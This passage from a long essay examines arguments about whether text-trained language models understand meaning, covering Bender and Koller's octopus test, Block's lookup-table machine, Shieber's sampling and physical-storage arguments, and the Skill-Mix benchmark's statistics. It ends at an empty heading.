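Evidence can count against the prediction, but less easily than it seems. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, pointed out in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that the prediction is only that the system would fail some test, so passing any one test doesn't refute it. A prediction about a specific test is much easier to refute, and Bender and Koller made one. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem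 was beyond any pure language model. By Michael's account, GPT-3 soon got such sums right. This made their prediction wrong, though it is weak evidence of understanding, because a model could have memorised the answer to three plus five.

No reply, however good, can count against the definition, as Bender and Koller's remarks on translation illustrate. Researchers had begun to train translation programs on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that the result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, and they could say the same about any other success.

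Bender and Koller can define meaning this way, but they can't predict failure from the definition alone. They also need the premise that useful replies require a connection between words and the world. Each specific, useful reply from a system trained only on text is evidence against that premise. Someone who responds to every success by saying that the task didn't need meaning can no longer use the absence of meaning to predict failure.

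Bender and Koller stressed different claims when they discussed the paper online with other researchers in 2020. Bender wrote that the point "isn't really whether O [the octopus] could fool A [the person it writes to]" but what the octopus's input lacks. Koller agreed with a summary that said some test would always expose a learner that had seen only form, and added that "unrestricted communication" would eventually do it. Unlike Koller's claim, which could turn out to be false, Bender's doesn't depend on anything the octopus writes.

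The octopus also differs from John Searle's older Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. Searle supposes that the answers are perfect and denies that there is any understanding, whereas Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's answers will go wrong.

### The bear question from GPT-2 onwards

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear question in December 2019. When they only asked for help, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a short scene in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only sticks, begs a survivalist for advice, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear, run to the store and later fetch a gun. In another, he says, "Take your gun," although Robinson has just said he has nothing but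 sticks. In others, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head or strap them to his chest. One continuation turns into a local news report about a grizzly that officials examine and release.

Each sentence is more or less fluent, but the passages don't keep to the facts of the scene. Bender and Koller conclude that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks without knowing what the words mean. Marcus and Davis (2020) similarly wrote that GPT-2's stories could seem to reflect deep understanding, but that the model's representations were "thin" and its knowledge was "never reliable".

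Michael thinks such tests are unfair to GPT-2 because it was trained to continue web text, not to give advice. A web page with a cry for help about a bear is more likely to be a story or a joke than a survival guide, and "You're not going to get away with this!" is a plausible line in a story. A model may therefore have useful information but not give it. This defence explains the bad advice better than it explains the gun, since a competent storyteller would have remembered that Robinson didn't have one.

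OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, in June 2020, a month before Bender and Koller presented their paper. Branwen tried the bear prompts on it and got reasonable-sounding advice, but only after adjusting the prompt. Michael objected that a castaway with a bear behind her needs someone who helps without such adjustments. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong user tried GPT-3 on examples that Marcus had used to show that GPT-2 understood no more than ELIZA, and it handled them all well.

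Marcus and Davis still found failures. For instance, GPT-3 wrongly predicted what would follow from stirring lemonade with a cigarette, then produced irrelevant text. Other researchers were more impressed. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's common sense had been "near zero" and that GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told colleagues that GPT-3 was "definitely much more than a party trick" after he had tried to expose it with logic questions.

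Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly without coaxing. But developers have also trained them on human ratings and often on images, so they aren't language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Bender and Koller say that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data of the right kind. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so it is the fairer test of their prediction, even though its advice was worse.

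Critics still disagree about how much of the prediction has failed. Some think language models have disproved it for the bear and catapult examples as well as the sum. Others reply that nobody has trained a system on two castaways' messages and then asked it about bears.

### An internet of bears

This disagreement depends on a difference in what the octopus and a real language model learn from. Two castaways' small talk contains very little about bears, whereas the internet has park leaflets, hunters' memoirs, reports of attacks and a good deal about how sticks break. A very intelligent reader of all this might give good advice without being able to recognise a bear by sight.

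Bender and Koller answer the objection that models see a huge amount of text by saying that the amount is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But variety matters too. A thousand more years of messages about mangos wouldn't teach the octopus much about bears, but a manual on wild animals might. If nobody has ever mentioned a bear on the cable, we can't tell whether the octopus failed because it lacked contact with the world or because it lacked the right text.

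People also learn about bears from text. Most people who know what to do in a bear attack have never been in one. Bender and Koller could answer that these readers already know what a stick is and what it is like to run, which lets them understand what they read. The disagreement is then about whether a large enough body of text about sticks and running can replace that experience.

Bender and Koller also argue that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that doesn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Their argument leaves out the possibility that the octopus learns general rules or builds an internal model from text. The octopus they describe does more than memorise, because it guesses that a reply that suited a message about mangos will also suit one about coconuts.

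The bear question is a poor test for a model trained on the internet, however, because its training data contains the answer. Michael thinks GPT-3 was roughly recalling wildlife advice from that data, which has little to do with coping with a new situation.

The question also doesn't specify the bear's species. The usual advice in North America is to fight back if a black bear attacks but to play dead if a grizzly does, so whether to use the sticks depends on the species. Two prompts that differ only in the species would expose a model that reacts only to the word "bear", but not one that retrieves leaflets, since the leaflets cover both species. To expose the second kind of model, the tester would have to change the scene so that neither piece of advice fits, for example by putting the bear on the far side of a deep gorge.

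The catapult is a better starting point because A has just invented it, so no manual exists. A tester could halve the length of the rope in A's instructions and see whether the model's suggestions change in the right way. A reply like "Cool idea, great job!" would fit both versions, so it wouldn't show whether the model had understood the instructions.

### How the octopus might learn "lavender"

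If a model trained only on text passed many tests of this kind, it would have robust competence and quite possibly an internal model of catapults. Bender and Koller could still say that its words didn't refer to anything. But the definition also raises the question of how much of meaning is missing from text.

Michael continues the story. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages where every colour word belongs on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what any of these words refer to. It follows the cable to A's island and asks A to show it examples of something light, dark, warm and so on. After a few examples, it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land."

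Bender accepted something close to this in the 2020 discussion, writing that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle learn a lot by combining it with the patterns in language. The word "lavender" may have referred to nothing while the octopus was underwater, but it is much harder to argue that the octopus had learned nothing about lavender by then.

Some text may contain clues to its own meaning. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They argue that it couldn't run a program, because it has only seen code and never what the code does. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which are lines stating what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had given it the ability to recognise and interpret them.

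Michael answers that next-token prediction would teach this anyway. After the text "assertEquals(f(x),", the value of *f* at *x* usually comes next. To predict it reliably, a model has to work out the value, but it doesn't need to be told what a unit test is. Arithmetic texts also give both the problem and the answer, and much of mathematics, including the machine-checked proofs of 2026, concerns objects that no one can see or touch. Bears are different because a reader of text can check claims about them only against other such claims.

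### "Stochastic parrots"

A more famous paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), soon followed the octopus paper. Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, had asked Bender whether she knew of any papers on the possible downsides of ever larger language models, and the two then wrote one with colleagues. Bender (2026) says in *Stochastic Parrots* that Google made it "an enormous news story by firing my co-authors". Quanta Magazine describes the result as a kind of civil war among language researchers.

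"Stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Unlike an ordinary parrot, which repeats what it has heard, such a system can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Later researchers tried to prove, by counting, that a model's paragraphs are too unusual to be copies. Such a proof would show that the model does more than repeat its training data, but the model could still be a stochastic parrot.

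The phrase can express either of Bender and Koller's claims. Some people use it to predict that language models will produce only plausible filler, and specific, correct answers are evidence against that prediction. Others mean that a model's words have no connection to the world, whatever the model can do with them. Bender has kept to the view that language models don't understand. The outline of *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023), a talk given ten months after ChatGPT appeared, includes a section on why they don't "understand".

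As Rapaport recalls, Alan Turing in 1950 compared his test for machines to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Questioning exposes a student who has only learnt by rote, but a stochastic parrot might answer every question correctly and, on Bender and Koller's definition, still understand nothing.

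## The machine that memorises every conversation

Bender and Koller's conclusion about a system that gets every answer right depends on how they define meaning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block reached a similar conclusion without defining meaning. He described a machine that always replies sensibly, explained how it works, and expected readers to agree that it has no intelligence.

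Block argued against defining intelligence as success in the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

### Aunt Bertha at the keyboard

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. To make the replies sound like one person, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would type.

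The machine only searches this list. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the next sentence, B. If the judge then types C, it picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence. The machine can seem to remember things because it looks up the whole conversation so far. If the judge mentioned being a dentist half an hour ago, it picks only from conversations that include that remark.

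Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other, and their brilliant games aren't evidence of Jones's ability.

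Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly to anything does not logically entail intelligence, because whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how it was produced. His machine has robust competence for an hour but no internal model of anything it talks about. Queloz and Beckmann linked competence to internal models only for human agents, and Block's machine is the extreme case of a system outside that limit.

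Block's argument rules out intelligence only in systems whose processing is as elementary as looking up a list. He says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. He also thinks that Martians could be intelligent while processing information very differently from us.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that a lookup table must lack thoughts. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Other software could in principle convert it automatically into a table of everything it would ever say. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should also credit the table with them, since the table is only a faster version of the same program. Block had already written that a table created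 by a cosmic accident would be as unintelligent as one written by people, because it only matches each message to a stored reply. Block and McDermott therefore disagree about whether work done before the conversation can count as thinking.

### What a sample of conversations can show

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956. But he argues that a judge can still establish, with a tiny chance of error, that a real machine does not work like Block's.

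A program that stores answers only to the questions on a test needs very little memory. It would need an enormous table only if it could also answer the questions that nobody asked. So Shieber has to show that a limited number of conversations can provide evidence about all the others.

He compares the problem to a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red region, the region very probably covers more than half the board. The board represents all possible sequences of messages from a judge, and the red region represents those to which the machine would reply sensibly.

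Shieber says a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly to at least 75% of them. A machine without the capacity could still pass by luck, and Shieber calculates an upper limit on the probability of this as follows.

1. A machine that fails on half of all sequences should fail on about *k*/2 of those in the sample.
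2. To pass, it must fail on no more than *k*/4, which is half the expected number.
3. A standard result called a Chernoff bound says that if the expected number of failures is μ, the probability of getting a fraction δ fewer is less than e^(−μδ²/2).
4. With μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2, this is e^(−*k*/16). Worse machines are even less likely to pass.

| Conversations in the sample | Upper limit on the chance of a lucky pass |
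|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 23 |
| 100 | 1 in 520 |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

For 300 conversations, Shieber's paper gives about 1 in 10¹⁰, which does not follow from the formula. He adds that testers who examined as many agents as there are people should expect no lucky passes, whereas the formula gives an upper limit of 58 among eight billion. His conclusion is still right because that limit is loose. A machine that succeeds on exactly half of all sequences has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁷ of passing at least 225 out of 300.

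The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one takes more tests. Shieber suggests that someone might want 80%, but doubts that every intelligent person would score above 85%. With a pass mark of 82.5%, midway between the two, his general formula requires 12,000 conversations to bring the limit down to 1 in 140 million. A large enough sample can distinguish a capable machine from a lucky one as long as there is some gap between the two figures.

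### The table runs out after 140 words

The size of the table depends on how many different things a judge might say. Shieber uses Shannon's estimate that English contains about one bit of information per character. This makes a text of *n* characters about as unpredictable as *n* coin tosses, so there are about 2ⁿ likely texts of that length, and every extra character doubles the number. Only the judge's words count because they determine the machine's replies, as McDermott points out.

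If each entry takes only one bit, a table of *S* bits can cover every likely text of up to log₂ *S* characters. If the table covers only half the texts, as Shieber's threshold allows, the texts can be only one character longer.

Shieber then makes the table as large as physics might permit. Storing a bit in a region less than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This limit allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670 by his reckoning, so a table that filled the universe could only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

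The limit grows with the logarithm of storage, so large errors in the storage estimate make little difference. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still cover only about 800 words. The estimate of how predictable English is matters more. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, which agrees with Shieber's five bits per word. But Block guesses that only 10¹⁵ of these make sense. That would halve the bits per word and double the limit to about 270 words, still only a minute or two of talk.

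### A table also has to answer in time

A table that filled the universe would be useless in conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes this delay into account. He first recalculates the limit without the delay and gets 36.6 seconds of speech. In that time, the machine could receive signals only from storage within 36.6 light-seconds, and a table of that radius supports a conversation of 27.2 seconds. Repeating the calculation with the smaller radius lowers the limit to 27.1 seconds, where it settles. The limit then no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

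Other work in physics implies that the information a region can hold grows with its surface area rather than its volume, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds, or about 60 words. Shieber's summary of the paper, *…“blockhead” argument…*, gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", but his calculations get that low only for a more realistic machine, a sphere with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre. It would run out of storage after 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

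In 1981 Block anticipated the objection that his machine was too big to exist, replying that it only had to be logically possible because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that electron-sized creatures could record the conversations on tapes small enough to fit in a human head. Shieber answers that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter can be divided.

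Block later gave up the physical claim but kept the logical one. In comments on the forum LessWrong, posted under the name NedBlock (2010), he wrote that the machine is of course impossible and that "the point is a conceptual one". This time he said it had the intelligence of a jukebox. He also explained that it could reply to a judge who described a scientific theory unknown to its programmers, because they would have written a reply to every possible string of letters, including every correct or incorrect description of a laser.

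So Block and Shieber can both be right. A definition of intelligence has to cover every logically possible machine, including Block's, but someone who wants to know what an actual machine is doing can ignore machines too big to fit in the universe. McDermott says that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in the same way, arguing that he meant his test to work only in the actual world.

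### A table the size of a language model

A language model has far less memory than the universe, so the same calculation gives a much lower limit. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of memory. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 44. At five bits per word, a complete table of that size could cover only about nine words, the length of "How many rivers flow through the city of Budapest?"

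Even this limit is generous, because it allows only one bit for each reply. Replies of a hundred words would take about 500 bits each, which lowers the limit to prompts of seven words. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible prompts of a hundred words, and the model's whole memory could hold one-bit replies to fewer than one in 10¹³⁷ of them.

If the model replied sensibly to three quarters of a large random sample of such prompts, it couldn't be using a complete table. A researcher could conclude this without knowing anything about the training data or looking inside the network. But the calculation assumes that each prompt needs its own entry. A program that retrieves the nearest stored text or reacts to keywords can use one entry for many prompts.

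### Rules that cover many prompts

McDermott gives an example of how much space a simple rule can save. A judge introduces himself as Pradeep and tells the machine he will ask for his name later. A complete table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, each with its own copy of the rest of the conversation. A program that stores the name in a labelled slot and copies it back when the judge asks needs only one branch for every name.

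Such rules can be very short. Block notes that Weizenbaum's ELIZA took about 200 lines of code. It could respond to any message, so its small size is not a sign of intelligence. A judge can expose it only because many of its replies are poor.

Block suggested that a machine with a few tables and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. He admitted that the tricks only delay the point at which the tables become too large, but thought they might delay it long enough.

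McDermott insists that the table must be complete, because otherwise the argument depends on tricks that nobody has described. He estimates that a judge typing mostly common words, with a limit of 500 characters, could send about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn. Storing names in slots hardly reduces that number. He argues that finding tricks to reduce it enough would take serious research into how people represent knowledge and follow a topic.

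When McDermott wrote this, no program had come close to passing a serious Turing test. Language models can now hold a long conversation without anything like a complete table, so his dispute with Block about the tricks has become a practical one. Training has somehow reduced an impossibly large table to about a trillion numbers, and we can't tell from their number whether they encode a collection of heuristics or an internal model of what people talk about.

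Shieber adds a premise to get from the claim that a machine is not a lookup table to the claim that it is intelligent. He proposes that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of messages without needing storage that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. The arguments from sampling and physics show only that a machine meets this condition, and Shieber says that some other argument against the Turing test might still succeed.

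Block had already considered a condition of this kind and called it ad hoc. Adopting it also means conceding his main point, since the condition concerns how the machine works and not only what it says. He imagined a possible counterexample, a computer that works out a person's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its storage needn't grow exponentially, yet Block thought it arguably unintelligent. He said much the same of a computer that simulated a person's neurons, though in 2002 he told Shieber that this part of the paper went too far.

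The shortcut that matters most for language models is a large collection of narrow rules that happen to work together, and neither side in this exchange considers it. Shieber's count does not rule it out, and the theorems that limit solutions other than lookup tables hold only under further assumptions about the task.

### Prompts that people actually send

The error limit of e^(−*k*/16) holds only if the judge draws conversations independently and is equally likely to draw any possible conversation. Real prompts are very different from such a sample. Many users ask how to boil an egg or want help with a cover letter, while almost all possible hundred-word prompts will never occur to anyone.

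This makes a large but incomplete table much more useful. At five bits per word, the hypothetical trillion-parameter model could store 6.4 billion replies of 500 words. If most prompts resembled one of a few billion stored ones, a program could do well on a random sample of them by retrieving the reply to the closest match. We could then draw a conclusion from the sample about the prompts people usually send, but not about the far larger number they could send.

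Testers can get round this by putting random material into a prompt. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹³ pairs of seven-digit numbers to add, five times the number of bits in the model. If the model gets most of a random sample of these sums right, it has not stored the answers one by one. It may still be using a bag of heuristics, but it must have some method that works on pairs of numbers it has never seen. Researchers have since applied similar counting to paragraphs and an actual training corpus.

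In a real conversation, a judge can also base each question on the previous answer and test a suspected weakness. Shieber observes that choosing tests this way can in theory reduce the error much faster than independent random sampling.

### Demonstrations for an audience

Shieber took his approach from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In these proofs, one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter wants to convince Victoria that two large networks of dots and lines are not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one she picked. Peter can always work out the answer if the networks differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, so his chance of being right *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ.

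Victoria ends up convinced, but a record of the exchange should not convince anyone else, because only she knows that her choices were random and secret. She could have told Peter the answers beforehand, and the record would look the same.

Shieber argues that conversations with machines have the same limitation. If a presenter asks only questions that the program's developers have prepared it for, the audience sees a fluent, sensible exchange that is no evidence of a general capacity. He calls this a "cooked demo", and says it has made many language software researchers sceptical of published transcripts. Onlookers who want to be sure have to ask their own questions. Readers of scientific papers face a similar problem, but they can rely on other scientists to repeat the experiment and sometimes catch a fraud.

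Even asking the questions in person isn't always enough. Shieber wrote a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once with the method Jones used at chess. It sends each judge's messages to the other judge, so the two judges have an intelligent conversation with each other.

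## Skill-Mix: paragraphs too unusual to have been copied

Shieber's calculation rules out a table with an entry for every possible prompt, but a model could still copy answers from its training data for the prompts it actually gets. To rule that out, researchers need prompts whose answers are unlikely to appear there. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used such prompts, asking models to combine randomly chosen language skills in a short text on an unusual topic. They then estimated how many of the combinations a training corpus could contain.

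### A duel in three sentences

The test draws on 101 skills, such as metaphor and spatial reasoning, and 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. A program picks *k* skills and one topic at random. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and has to write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that show all *k* skills. It can then revise its answer.

In one task with *k* = 4, the topic was dueling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (applying a rule that usually holds to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a duelist calls the duel a "dance with steel" and says victory is as certain as an object falling to the ground. The duelist claims to be nimble, "just like most others of my reputation", and says only uneven ground could cause a loss. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4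 corrected this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers also tried some four-skill tasks themselves, and each took them more than seven minutes.

A text can earn *k* + 3 points, one for each of the *k* skills and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and being short enough. GPT-4 grades each text three times, and the majority decides each point. Every model writes three texts per combination, and only the best one counts. The table gives the percentage of combinations whose best text earned full marks.

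| Model | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, harder version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The harder version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name. Some models had used names as a shortcut, for example by writing that a listener recognised a remark as a red herring. Giving no points for named skills was alone enough to cut GPT-3.5-turbo's score at *k* = 4 from 8% to 1%, but it cut GPT-4's only from 52% to 45%.

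### How many combinations could a corpus contain?

There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose *k* skills from *N*, so with *T* topics there are C(*N*, *k*) · *T* combinations. The 84 less common skills and 100 topics give about 3.1 billion combinations at *k* = 5 and 41 billion at *k* = 6. But a training corpus also has billions of sentences, so Yu and colleagues had to estimate how many combinations it would cover.

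1. Let *p*ₛ be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, and *p*ₜ the average share that concern a given topic. If skills and topics occur independently, a passage contains a particular combination with an average probability of *p*ₛᵏ · *p*ₜ.
2. A corpus of *L* sentences has about *L* places where a passage could start. It should therefore contain about *p*ₛᵏ · *p*ₜ · *L* passages for each combination.
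3. Suppose that each of these passages shows a different combination, and that the model succeeds on every combination in the corpus. These assumptions allow for as much copying as possible.
4. If the model's success rate is α, the share of its successes that could be copies is then at most *p*ₛᵏ · *p*ₜ · *L* / α.
5. This share is below two thirds, so more than a third of the successes are new, if α > (3/2) · *p*ₛᵏ · *p*ₜ · *L*.

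Yu and colleagues estimated the frequencies by having GPT-4 look for skills and topics in samples from RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They concluded that *p*ₛ is at most 0.0144, *p*ₜ at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 50 billion.

At *k* = 5, these figures give a threshold of about 10%, and GPT-4 scored 12% on the harder version. Adding a sixth skill lowers the threshold to 0.15%, but GPT-4 still scored 8%. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it correctly combined skills and topics in ways its training data did not.

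The margin at *k* = 5 is too narrow to support this. The score comes from at most 100 combinations, so its standard error is at least three percentage points, and GPT-4 beat the threshold by less than two. The threshold also rises in proportion to the size of the corpus, and would exceed GPT-4's score of 12% if the model had trained on more than about 1.4 trillion tokens of similar text. A later paper, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), puts the chance of finding a random five-skill combination in 2 trillion tokens at 11% and compares GPT-4's 12% directly with that figure. However, requiring a third of successes to be new raises the threshold to 17%. But at *k* = 6, GPT-4 would still pass with a corpus of 60 trillion tokens.

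The assumption of independence matters more. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups takes too much computation. Some skills clearly go together. The fallacy of accident, which is on their list, is by definition a misapplied statistical syllogism. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses only the literary and rhetorical skills from Skill-Mix, because the other categories overlap more.

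Suppose each skill after the first is *m* times as likely in a passage that already shows the ones before it. The threshold then rises by a factor of *m*ᵏ⁻¹. At *k* = 5, *m* = 1.05 is enough to raise the threshold above GPT-4's score. At *k* = 6, *m* = 2 raises it to only 4.7%, but *m* = 2.5 raises it to 14%.

Another problem is that Yu and colleagues measured frequencies in three-sentence passages, but an answer at *k* = 6 can have five sentences. If the frequencies grow in proportion to length, the threshold at *k* = 6 rises to about 5%. GPT-4 would still pass, unless the skills were also noticeably correlated. Yu and colleagues call their result a guarantee, which is too strong, but the result at *k* = 6 is still good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply copying whole combinations.

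### Templates and lenient graders

A model can produce a new combination of skills without a new method. It might learn one adaptable phrase for each skill, insert the topic and join the phrases. In an example that Yu and colleagues modelled on GPT-4's real output, a text about sewing compares stitches to notes in a symphony. It then introduces a red herring, turning to birdsong with the words "but speaking of symphonies, have you ever noticed". The same phrase would work with almost any noun in place of "symphonies".

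A stock of 84 such phrases could cover all 41 billion combinations at *k* = 6. A text that suits only one combination has about 35 bits of specificity, but a template can supply those bits through seven separate choices of about 5 bits each. The sentence limit forces at least two skills into the same sentence, but a template can meet it by joining two phrases with a semicolon.

A careful grader can catch some templates. The sewing text was also supposed to contain *modus ponens*, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". It has an "if" and a "then" but no statement that P is true, so it got no point for the skill. A tester could make templates harder to use by requiring the skills to depend on one another. For example, the red herring might have to distract from the conclusion of the *modus ponens*.

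Some graders are much more lenient than others. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own texts at *k* = 3, it gave full marks on 47% of combinations, whereas GPT-4 gave it full marks on only 2%. Yu and colleagues found a smaller bias of this kind among GPT models. Leniency inflates scores more when only the best of three texts counts. If a grader wrongly passes 4% of texts, and its mistakes are independent from one text to the next, a model that never succeeds will get full marks on about 12% of combinations, which is what GPT-4 scored at *k* = 5. Grading each text three times doesn't help if the grader keeps making the same mistake.

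Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's texts, and their grades differed from one another about as much as GPT-4's grades differed from their average. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for a human grader, but "correctly illustrates a skill" is a loose standard for both people and GPT-4.

### Why lower loss might teach combinations

Two of the Skill-Mix researchers, Arora and Goyal, had already proposed a theory of why prediction would teach models to combine skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes three main assumptions.

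- Each piece of text requires several skills, which some unknown process has chosen at random.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a piece, and its errors on them closely track its *excess loss*. This is the part of the loss that remains after subtracting the unavoidable unpredictability of text.
- Excess loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training data. Making both ten times larger roughly halves it.

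They illustrate the second assumption with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that can only guess who feared violence has one bit of loss, as with Janelle's pronoun, and all of it is excess loss.

The proof begins with the pieces of text that a model gets wrong. Because skills are spread randomly over the pieces, these errors can't be heavily concentrated on a large share of the skills, so the model must be fairly competent at most of them. To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join pieces of text two at a time. A joined piece has up to twice the error rate of a single one, since a mistake in either half counts. If the excess loss then halves, the error rate on joined pieces returns to the earlier rate on single pieces,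 and the guarantee for pairs of skills becomes as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills.

Each further halving doubles the number of skills. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent at most of 10,000 skills. Three tenfold increases in scale would make it equally competent at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups, and the larger corpus has only 10¹³ tokens, so the model can't have seen most of the groups.

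This gives a reason to expect new combinations from prediction alone, but the proof sets a lower bar for combining skills than Skill-Mix does. The two skills in a pair can come from different halves of a joined piece, so the model may never have to use them together. The theory also concerns answering questions about a text, and Arora and Goyal leave writing to future work. The theory doesn't specify how the model reduces its loss, so a large collection of narrow rules would satisfy it as well as an internal model would. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the guarantee covers only text like the training data, and that a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations.

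### Learning to combine

Zhao and colleagues tested whether small models could learn to combine skills from examples. They fine-tuned two models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4 that each showed one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other kinds of skill, such as logic and everyday physics, which the models had seen only one at a time.

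At *k* = 3, the success rate of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat rose from 4% to 37%, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 8% to 49%. Mistral's rate also rose from 1% to 26% at *k* = 4 and to 13% at *k* = 5, though no training text had combined so many skills. As a control, the researchers trained LLaMA only on texts with one skill. Its success rate on single skills rose from 46% to 87%, but it reached only 5% at *k* = 3. Because GPT-4 had written the training texts and graded the answers, the researchers also had Claude 3 Opus grade one of the models. Its marks were higher overall but showed a similar improvement.

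Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. This goes further than Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can combine only as many skills as its training texts do. But the meta-skill might be little more than knowing how to fit several devices into a few sentences, and that knowledge would also transfer to new skills.

Tasks in which each step uses the result of the previous one are harder to solve with a template, and a program can check the answers. On such tasks, training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on individual mathematical skills, but they nearly always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training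 on single skills did not reliably transfer to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved the single skills.

Practice on short combinations can also transfer to longer ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes models that were trained only on chains of three operations and then tested on new chains of two to eight. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy by an average of about 40 percentage points compared with training on worked examples alone. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models that practiced on chains got 43% of new chains right, while models that practiced on single operations got 15%. Copying can't explain success on new chains, and a stock phrase for each operation wouldn't produce the right final answer.

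### Combining skills in 2026

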